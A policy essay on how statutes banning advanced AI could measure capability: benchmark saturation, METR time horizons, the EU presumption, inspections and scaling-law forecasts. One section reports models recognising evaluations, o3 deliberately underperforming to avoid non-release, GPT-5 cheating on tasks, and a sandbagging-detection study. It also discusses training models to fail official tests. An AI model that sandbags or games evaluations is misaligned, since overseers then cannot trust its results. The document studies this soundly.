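> No person may possess an AI system that completes more of the tasks in Schedule 1 than the reference model when an inspector runs both in the same week with the same tools and the same budget.

Comparing a model with a reference model has an advantage over using an ordinary pass mark. If the tasks become too easy, officials can write harder ones without changing the legal limit, because the reference model attempts them too. Misjudging a task's difficulty also matters less when both models face the same task.

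But a model's score depends on its prompts and tools, whereas a piece of steel is equally detectable whoever carries it through a metal detector. A new technique might double the new model's score without raising the reference model's. Inspectors would have to decide whether the new model had become more capable or the reference model's software was out of date.

The limit also has to be a model that somebody has already built. That works for a ban on going beyond today's systems or on large gains in a skill such as hacking, but not for the main ban on superintelligence, because the government would have to keep a superintelligent system to recognise others. A drafter could instead set the limit at a margin above the reference model, for example by banning any system that does better on nine tasks out of ten. But nobody knows how large a margin would amount to superintelligence, and a margin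 on one set of tasks may mean much less on another.

### How quickly a test wears out

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no other AI had solved. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

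Suppose that in July 2025 a legislature had banned any AI that scored above 50% on Tier 4. The limit would have looked generous, at ten times the best score to date, but developers would have passed it within 14 months. The test would still have shown that a model was over the limit, since 97.6% is plainly more than 50%. But legislators would have picked 50% as a sign of something extraordinary, and by the time a model reached it, they might no longer have thought the score meant that. If they then wanted a higher limit, they would have needed a different test, because Tier 4 cannot separate models that answer nearly everything correctly.

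### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by the time skilled people need for the task, not the time the model takes. The time horizon has no maximum score, which makes it attractive for a statute.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR arrives at the number. Version 1.1 of the test has 228 software tasks. Typically about four software engineers attempt each one, and METR averages the times of those who succeed (it uses the geometric mean, so one very slow person has less effect). Then each AI makes several attempts. METR fits a curve to the results, in which *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes:

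ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*

A higher *a* means a more capable model, and a higher *b* means its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*).

The choice of 50% makes a large difference. If a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and *b* is 0.7, it succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about seven hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 17 minutes. A statute that banned systems able to "complete" a week's work would have to specify how often they must succeed to count.

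Time-horizon estimates have wide error bars. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explained that the model had nearly saturated the test. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and it had few left. It had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

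The estimated horizon can depend heavily on the long tasks, as an extreme case shows. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* looks at how well OpenAI's model does when it answers without reasoning at length first. The available questions were mostly short, and the fitted horizon was 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, and assuming Astra would fail all of them, cut the horizon to about 19 minutes.

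Other choices the testers make also affect the result. The examples below come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, from a research note by METR (2026), and from ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*.

| Change in the analysis | Effect on time horizons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A new set of tasks | GPT-5 up 55%, one version of GPT-4 down 57% | METR |
| Correcting a modelling mistake | Recent models down by up to 20% | METR |
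| Counting people's failed attempts | Up 28% to 47% | ErnestScribbler |
| A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 | ErnestScribbler |

ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time barely changed under any of these variations in the human times, so the trend is much more reliable than any single score. This helps forecasters, but a criminal court has to judge one model and would have to rely on that model's less certain score.

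Equal steps on the scale also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The longest tasks they studied take people about 30 hours, and they saw no reason to assume longer ones would follow the same pattern.

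### A 100-hour ceiling

Suppose a legislature banned systems with a time horizon of more than 100 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, developers would reach the limit in 3.6 × log₂(100/27), or about 6.8 months, in June 2027, possibly before a bill introduced today became law.

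If the 27-hour figure were as uncertain, in proportion, as the one for Opus 4.6, the true horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to nearly 150 hours, so a company whose model measured 27 hours might already be over the 100-hour ceiling. A prosecutor who wanted even the bottom of the range to exceed 100 hours would have to wait about 11 months instead of 6.8. The newer tasks may give a tighter range, but testing the ceiling would still require somebody to write and time many tasks of well over 100 hours. Having two people attempt each of 50 such tasks would take at least 10,000 hours of skilled work, which at $100 an hour would cost at least $1 million, not including the cost of testing any models.

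The ceiling would also depend on which tasks count. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real projects are messier than benchmark tasks, with unclear goals and colleagues to consult. The comparison relies on converting scores from a different index, so the exact multiples are doubtful, but the gap is too large to ignore. If a statute banned systems that "can do 100 hours of human work" without naming the tasks, the two sides could present a jury with very different but credible figures for the same system.

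### The European presumption

The EU AI Act uses capability as its legal criterion and training computation as a shortcut for identifying it. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators judge with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The act elsewhere defines high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This definition also relies on a reference object, but one that changes whenever somebody builds a better model.

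Nobody has to measure this directly in most cases, because the law presumes high-impact capabilities in any model above the threshold of 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out what happens next:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it.
2. With the notice, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
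3. If the argument isn't well enough supported, the Commission rejects it and the model keeps its classification.

So the company has to prove the exception. For example, a company might have used 2 × 10^25 operations on an inefficient training run and produced a model well behind the leaders. The company has the test results, so it can show this more easily than the Commission could.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces, lists what the Commission must consider: the number of parameters, the data, the computation, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, and how many businesses and other users the model has. The number of users greatly affects how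 much harm a model might cause, though it has little to do with what the model can do. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation if it has new reasons.

The Commission must change the threshold when progress in algorithms or hardware makes this necessary. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, after the EU had amended other parts of the act. Since 2 August, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A few days before that date, its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A presumption is very useful to an office of that size because the office can require each company to make its own case instead of testing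 every model itself.

The arrangement is tolerable partly because a provider wrongly caught by the presumption only takes on some extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. If the same presumption were used to impose prison sentences, it would treat many harmless models as prohibited, and *Sandstrom* would bar it from an American criminal trial. A legislature could still use it in a licensing system, where a company above the threshold could not sell its model until it had rebutted the presumption.

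### Leaving the test to a regulator

A regulator can replace a test that no longer works much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. American courts have accepted this kind of delegation within limits, despite the objection that it lets officials decide what counts as a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the attorney general ban a new drug for up to 18 months, with criminal penalties, if this was necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Court found it sufficient that Congress had specified what the attorney general must consider.

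An AI statute could follow this pattern by describing the capability and letting a department choose the tests and pass marks. Congress would have to grant that power clearly. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, and the bump-stock case shows that courts can strike down a rule that stretches an old definition to cover a new device.

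Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 describes such a testing programme in some detail but sets no pass mark. The Department of Energy would run standardised and classified tests, with attackers as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors". Independent assessors would carry out "blind" evaluations where feasible. The department would revise its plan for permanent oversight at least once a year, but a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year.

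The British draft has a shorter review cycle. Before ministers prescribe precautions against improvements in skills such as hacking, they must publish the threats they have in mind and their evidence that the precautions will work. They must review this assessment at least every six months. At the same pace, time horizons would roughly triple between reviews. Regulations that set evaluation methods take effect unless Parliament objects, so ministers could replace a test quickly.

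### Asking an expert

Under section 13(2) of ControlAI's draft, the outcome of a case depends on whether an expert would call the improvement meaningful. Results from those evaluation methods are only evidence under section 13(3), so a company could be guilty below the official threshold or innocent above it.

This helps as tests age. An expert can disregard a benchmark that everyone knows has become too easy. The expert also has to rely on the evidence reasonably available at the time, so a company is not guilty because researchers found a weakness in its tests a year later.

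But the draft does not specify what to compare the system with. Suppose a company updates its model every month, and each update raises its success rate on a hacking test by three percentage points. No single update looks meaningful, yet after a year the rate has risen from 20% to 56%. A court could treat the year's work as one activity and compare the first model with the last, but a drafter could easily remove the doubt by setting a baseline date.

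The draft also does not specify what happens when experts disagree. In English negligence law, a doctor is usually not liable for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion supports, even if other doctors would have acted differently. If judges applied that approach here, a company could defend itself by finding a few respected evaluators who thought the gain was small. If the prosecution needed only one qualified expert, a company could be convicted on the judgment of the most worried expert in the field.

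Disagreement is likely even with very good access. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. A jury would hear the same evidence in a few days, from witnesses the parties had chosen.

### Inspections with secret tests

Section 25 of the British draft gives inspectors their own way to test a system. The minister can order a "challenge inspection" of a company that has monitoring duties, or of anyone reasonably suspected of working on superintelligence. The inspector may enter business premises "at a reasonable time" after showing proof of authority. The draft neither requires notice nor expressly allows surprise visits.

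Once inside, inspectors can run their own tests on any AI system. They can order the company not to keep a copy of the tests, and not to watch or record them except where it has to give technical help. The government may publish only general conclusions that do not reveal the methods. These rules are clearly meant to keep the company from seeing the questions and preparing its model for them.

Keeping the test questions secret from the company will be hard when the model runs on the company's own servers, because every question passes through them. An order not to record the questions works only if the company is trustworthy or inspectors can check its logging software. Inspectors could avoid the problem by running a copy of the model on government machines, but they would then have to protect some of the most valuable files in the world.

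Secret tests are hard to use in a criminal trial. English prosecutors must disclose material that might help the defence, and a jury can't convict someone on evidence that the defendant is not allowed to see. The company's lawyers would ask for the questions so that their own experts could look for faults in the marking. The government would then have to hand them over and write new ones, or refuse and risk the judge excluding the results. Secret test results are therefore more useful for deciding where to investigate, or for ordering a company to suspend its work, than for proving a crime.

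### Models that recognise a test

All four methods rely on test results, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to say whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people.

Models have also underperformed on purpose. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test along with documents indicating that a high score would prevent its release. In some runs, the model deliberately gave wrong answers. A capability ban would make this incentive real, since a high score could lead to the model's destruction. Future models' training data will probably include information about the law.

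Investigators cannot yet reliably detect when a model is hiding its abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere had one team train some models to hide their abilities and another team try to identify them, which the second team could not do reliably. Further training on correct answers restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to hide anything, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been hiding abilities.

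Testers have had some success when they could read a model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that when METR tested GPT-5 before its release, an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. The same review found many cases of cheating, which inflates a score, as the break-in at Hugging Face might have done. A prosecutor would therefore need to show that a high score came from the ability in question, though cheating by hacking might still be evidence of a different banned ability.

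A low score is much weaker evidence that a model lacks a banned ability than a genuine high score is that the model has it. Suppose 30 of 100 models have the ability, and a test catches 24 of them and never flags the 70 that lack it. Of the 76 models that pass, six have the ability, or 8%. If half of the 24 detect the test and underperform, 88 models pass and 18 of them have the ability, or 20%. A pass still gives an inspector some evidence that a model lacks the ability, but much less than it appears to.

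How much this matters depends on who has to prove what. In a criminal trial, an honest pass would often be enough for an acquittal, because the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but it should not be enough for a licence. METR gained confidence in its GPT-5 results partly from OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" meant to establish that the results were not misleading. A statute could count a pass only if the company gave similar answers about how it had produced the result, and could punish false answers.

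### Training a model to fail

Developers normally want high benchmark scores, and the usual worry is that they train their models on the questions. Under a ban, they would want low scores. A company could train its model to do badly on anything that resembled the official test without removing the underlying ability.

Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars. Their software recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. This worked because the test was public and always the same. But American law already banned "defeat devices", parts that make emissions controls less effective in normal driving, so the agency could act against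 Volkswagen even though the cars had passed the test.

An AI statute could create an equivalent offence.

> No person may train or configure an AI system so that it performs worse on an official evaluation than on comparable work.

To enforce this, an inspector could compare the model's official score with its score on similar tasks disguised as ordinary customer requests. A model might learn to hide its abilities without anyone intending it, so a large gap would not show who had caused it. The company's training records would help to establish who had.

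Officials can also make the test harder to train against by keeping the questions secret. They would still have to give fair notice of the law, but they could do this as exam boards do, by publishing the syllabus, the pass mark and some sample questions. Each use may reveal the questions, so inspectors would have to replace them regularly, which is expensive for long tasks.

Using several tests makes the overall result harder to game and reduces errors due to chance. Suppose there are five tests, each of which wrongly flags 5% of lawful systems and catches 80% of unlawful ones. If failing any one test counted as a violation, 23% of lawful systems would be wrongly found in violation. If a system had to fail at least three, that figure would fall to about 0.1%, and the tests would still catch 94% of unlawful systems. This arithmetic assumes that the tests err independently, but a model that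 can detect one official test can probably detect all five, so at least one should be designed not to resemble a test.

Regular revision keeps a test from going out of date, but it can change the legal status of models that have not changed. If the legal limit had been a time horizon of three hours, GPT-5 would have been lawful under METR's original tasks, where it scored 138 minutes, and unlawful under the January 2026 tasks, where it scored 214. Officials could run a reference model on both sets of tasks to measure how much of such a change came from the tasks, and adjust the limit to match. They should not adjust it, however, if the new test is simply better at finding a dangerous ability, and the owners will then need time to withdraw the model. Congress avoided this problem in 1988 by exempting every gun already in the country, but a similar exemption would be hard to justify for an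 AI system that a better test had just shown to be dangerous.

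## Predicting a model's capabilities before training

All of these tests require a trained model, which a developer deciding whether to start a training run does not yet have. With only a training plan and results from smaller models, the developer must predict what the run will produce. Researchers can predict an untrained model's average error very accurately, but they are much worse at predicting which tasks it will be able to do, and the two bills restrict those abilities.

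### Predicting the average error

Developers train a language model to predict the next token in a text, and its loss measures how bad its predictions are. To calculate the loss, they take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, drop the minus sign, and average the results. A lower loss is better. A loss of 1.80 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−1.80), or about 17%.

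A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its training computation, size or data. A simple version uses computation alone:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

- *L* is the loss.
- *C* is the number of operations used in training.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
- *A* sets the size of the avoidable loss, the part that more computation can remove.
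- *a* sets how quickly the avoidable loss shrinks as computation grows.

The developer trains several small models, finds the values of *E*, *A* and *a* that best fit their losses, and extends the curve to the planned run. If *E* is 1.60, *A* is 1,130 and *a* is 0.15, the avoidable loss is 0.80 at 10^21 operations and halves with every hundredfold increase in computation. The total loss falls from 2.40 at 10^21 operations to 2.00 at 10^23 and 1.80 at 10^25.

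OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a real forecast of this kind. Shortly after training began, and without using any partial results, the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own computer code. It fitted a curve to results from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and the prediction was very accurate.

Such forecasts probably work because the loss averages over a huge number of tokens. A model may learn one grammatical rule or historical fact suddenly, but it learns thousands of them at different times, so the average changes smoothly. The loss also reflects partial progress. If the probability the model assigns to the right token rises from 1% to 2%, the loss falls, even though the model would still almost always choose a different token.

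A scaling law applies only to one way of building models, and the small training runs used to fit it have to be done well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to predict a model with 268 million. The forecast depended mostly on how thoroughly they had tuned the training settings, such as how much the model changes after each batch of data. They could not estimate a reliable law after trying 16 combinations of settings at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256. They warned that even then, extending the curve compounds small errors.

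### From error to ability

A small mistake about the loss can become a large mistake about what a model can do. As an illustration, take an imaginary hacking task on which a model's chance of success is

1 / (1 + exp(40(*L* − 1.80)))

| Training operations | Loss | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.40 | Practically zero |
| 10^23 | 2.00 | 0.03% |
| 10^25 | 1.80 | 50% |

Suppose the developer forecasts a loss of 1.85 for the largest model and the actual loss is 1.80. The forecast is off by less than 3%, which is a good result. But a model with a loss of 1.85 would be expected to succeed 12% of the time, and the finished model succeeds 50% of the time.

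This developer was also lucky to know the formula. In practice, a developer has to estimate the 40 and the 1.80 from models that sometimes succeed. The model trained on 10^23 operations succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts, so a developer who tested it 1,000 times would probably see no successes and could not tell whether the ability was one training run away or ten.

Another example is a task with 100 steps in which one mistake ruins the whole attempt. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes the task 90% of the time. A forecaster who predicted 99% per step when the true figure was 99.9% would be wrong by less than one percentage point on each step but by more than 50 points on the task. In practice, mistakes are not independent, and a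 good agent notices and corrects some of its errors, so real completion rates would differ. But many of the abilities in the bills involve long chains of steps. An attacker has to find a weakness, get in, obtain a password and reach the right computer, and completing most of these steps may achieve nothing.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on tasks as well as its loss. Before training finished, the company registered predictions of the model's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

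OpenAI's method needed problems that the smaller models solved at least occasionally, because a trend can't be extrapolated from scores that are all zero. The method can therefore help predict how much better a model will become at something its predecessors can already do. But a legislature that bans a new ability needs predictions about the kind of hard problems that OpenAI left out. OpenAI acknowledged that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict" and said it planned to register forecasts for more capabilities before future training runs.

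### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10^22 training operations, when the score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 operations to make the same jump, so a developer who used one family's threshold to predict the other's would have been wrong.

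Experts can mistake a delay for a permanent limit. Even at its largest size, GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing, with about eight times as much computation and without the main changes they had proposed.

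*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the tests. More than 92% of the claimed examples in one large collection used one of two all-or-nothing measures: whether the model ranked the right option first, or whether its answer matched the correct one exactly. Under the second measure, an arithmetic answer with four of five digits correct scores zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits instead, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the small models scored above chance.

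Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss improved while the scores stayed flat, but this did not let them predict when the scores would rise.

Later research supports a position between the two. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied continuous measures to two broad tests of knowledge and still found a tipping point at a certain level of loss. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models trained to add numbers. The models differed only in the random values that set their starting points and the order of their training data. On longer sums, their results formed separate clusters instead of spreading around an average, even on a continuous measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concluded that the choice of measure explains some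 sudden jumps but not all of them.

It hardly matters to a court whether a jump is an artefact of strict marking, because a statute that bans breaking into networks also uses strict marking. An attack that fails at the last step has not broken in. The dispute matters more to a developer. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a task, the developer can get some warning by measuring partial progress, such as how many stages of an attack a small model completes. If the result depends on chance, as it did with the addition models, a company could follow the same plan twice and get one lawful model and one unlawful one.

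*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) found that multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 35%. It answers correctly if the other three options have 25%, 20% and 20%, but incorrectly if one of them has 45%. To forecast the score, a developer must therefore predict the probability the model will give to every wrong option as well as the right one.

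### How many abilities follow a trend

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often performance on a task follows a simple curve as the loss falls. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18, or 39%. On the others, scores rose and then fell, jumped, declined, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

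A curve from one laboratory may not apply in another. Two research groups trained models on some of the same data and tested them on the same common-sense questions. One group's results followed a clean trend while the other's went up and down, perhaps because the groups used different model designs and numbers of answer choices. Most of these models were small, and the paper acknowledges that better techniques may make forecasts more reliable. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still described reliable prediction of this kind as a challenge.

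Researchers have had more success with the less ambitious question of how high models trained with a given amount of computation tend to score. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 5,000 existing test results and evaluated roughly 2,000 more models. For each amount of initial training computation, they estimated a score that 98% of models would not exceed, even after further training. At 10^24 operations, the estimated limit was 54% on hard mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

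The paper then checks whether limits drawn from older models held for models released a few months later. They held on four of the six tests, where the share of models above the limit changed by less than two percentage points. In mathematics, newer models kept passing the old limit without using more initial computation. The paper warns that a completely new training method could raise the limit for any ability. A developer could use such a limit to say what a planned model would probably not exceed, but this works best for abilities that are not advancing quickly. The limit also describes the field as a whole, so it may not hold for a frontier company with methods that nobody else has used.

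### Reinforcement learning after the first stage

The scaling laws above cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model marks the results, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. This stage produces much of a current model's skill at mathematics, programming and working as an agent, so a forecast based on pretraining alone leaves out many of the abilities in the bills. Developers are also using more computation for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much for its o3 model as for o1.

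That paper proposed a scaling law for the second stage. If *R* is the share of test problems a model solves after *C* units of reinforcement learning, then

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here *R₀* is the model's success rate at the start and *R_max* is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited training. *M* is the amount of training that produces half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics for 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the model's success rate over the rest of the training.

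This is an impressive result, but it would not have helped a developer before training, because the researchers made the forecast with a pretrained model that was halfway through its reinforcement learning. They also held the model and the training data fixed, and took the test problems from the same collection as the training problems. Different training methods had different ceilings. Using more precise arithmetic in one part of the calculation raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and few lawyers would notice that change in a training plan.

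Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to connect pretraining and reinforcement learning in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained small models on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, and compared 36 combinations of the two stages. A model's loss after pretraining predicted quite well how many puzzles it would solve after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Language models trained on mathematical text showed a similar pattern, so a developer may eventually be able to forecast both stages together.

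Two of their other findings are less encouraging for a ban. They could not reliably identify the ceiling without very long runs, because the early part of the curve looks much the same whether the ceiling is high or low. They also found that on hard puzzles, reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that the models had almost never made before. A company that tested its model just before reinforcement learning could truthfully report that an ability was practically absent, then produce it through that training.

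Training on one subject can also change a model's performance in others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained one model from Alibaba and one from Google on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tasks in other fields one improved while the other got worse. The Alibaba model's success rate on a planning puzzle, for example, rose from 3.8% to 9.9%. Cheng and colleagues concluded that success in the trained subject does not reliably predict changes in other subjects. This weakens a company's argument that its model cannot have become better at hacking because the company trained it on something else.

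*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size and training settings vary predictably with the amount of computation, but noted that few scaling laws exist for reinforcement learning. *L(C)* also leaves out the computation a model uses while working on a task, which a customer can increase later.

### Past forecasts and what happened

Forecasters can avoid some of these difficulties by extending the trend in the best scores to date, without asking how developers will achieve the next ones. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of doing this on 38 existing models. The best methods first predicted a general measure of ability from a model's release date, then predicted test scores from that measure. For the leading models, they were typically off by eight to ten percentage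 points. Predicting scores directly from computation was typically off by about 12 points.

They then forecast January 2026 scores on three harder tests, making one forecast for a simple software setup and, where they had the data, another for the best setup available. Around the turn of 2025, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, answered questions about the same tests in a separate survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results.

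| Test | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 54% simple, 87% best | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 55% simple, 66% best | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts score 1) | 0.73 simple | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The survey did well on software and AI research, and these forecasts contain useful information. But both groups badly underestimated hacking, an ability that both bills restrict. Pimpale and colleagues also expected AI to match the human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, and it did so about a year early. That was within their 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033, but such a wide interval would be little use to anyone deciding whether a particular training run was legal. They had warned that their method did not account for models that reason at length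 before answering.

The survey's median respondent also saw a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025, which it did. According to Epoch AI, many respondents doubted that models could give meaningful help to people without expertise. S. 5493 makes that kind of "uplift" a precursor trait. The 30% forecast shows how a company could sincerely think a banned ability unlikely and then build it within the year. This one outcome does not show that the forecasters were badly calibrated, since events with a 30% chance happen quite often.

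Forecasts for 2026 did worse. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened by October. Todd, a writer on AI, had expected faster progress than most forecasters on the same panel, but still underestimated it on both of the tests below.

| Test | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
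| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |

Experts also appear to have underestimated how soon AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

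Todd found that superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast of AI companies' revenue may also turn out too high, and most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on employment or economic output by now. But people mostly underestimated how well models would do on tests of their capabilities. This is the more dangerous error under a ban, because a developer that underestimates its next model may start a training run that produces an illegal model.

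These were mostly outsiders' predictions about the whole field. A company forecasting its own next model should do better, because it knows the planned computation, the data and the results of its small experiments, and it can revise the forecast as training proceeds. But without a public record of companies' forecasts, outsiders cannot check how much better, and a company that wants permission to train has a reason to predict low capabilities.

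### What a developer could honestly claim

A careful developer could still say a good deal before a frontier training run.

| Claim | Could an honest developer make it? |
|---|---|
| "The loss will be between 1.77 and 1.83." | Yes, if well-tuned small models used the same data and methods |
| "The model will probably score between 45% and 75% on this test." | Yes, if earlier models already score well above zero and past forecasts were about this accurate |
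| "The model will probably be better at programming than our last one." | Yes, if the plan uses more computation and a proven method |
| "There is about a one-in-five chance that it will pass this hacking test." | Yes, as a judgement, ideally with a record of earlier forecasts |
| "The model will not be able to hack into a protected network." | No |

The range in the second row has to be wide. If a method's typical error has been eight percentage points, a developer who expects 60% should allow for about 16 points either way, and Cybench shows that the result can still fall outside that range. The developer also has to name the test, the software and the running budget, because a forecast for one setup does not apply to a better one.

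Comparisons with an existing model are safer than predictions about a new ability. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on an earlier finding that pretrained models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, provided they learned from the same data. If a company has tested a model thoroughly and plans another with the same data and methods but half the computation, it can reasonably say that the new model is unlikely to do anything important that the old one cannot. This could help a university or a small company working well behind the leaders, but it does not help a company at the frontier, which usually trains a new model to go beyond the old one.

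Nobody can guarantee before training that a more capable model will lack a named ability. Failures by smaller models are weak evidence. A developer could test a hypothetical model trained with 10^23 operations a thousand times and see no successes, even though the next larger model would succeed half the time. Leaving hacking out of the training data may lower the risk, but a model can become better at hacking by learning to program. The developer could give a low probability that the model will have the ability and explain that estimate. The probability might be very low if the ability is far beyond anything earlier models have shown. But under a law that bans possession of any system with the ability, the developer would still start training without knowing whether it could legally keep the model.

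## What a developer could be required to prove before training

A law that judges compliance before training has to ask the developer for something other than a guarantee. Legislators have five main options.

| Route | What the developer submits | Who decides | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | A description of the planned training | A government department | Rules the department has yet to write |
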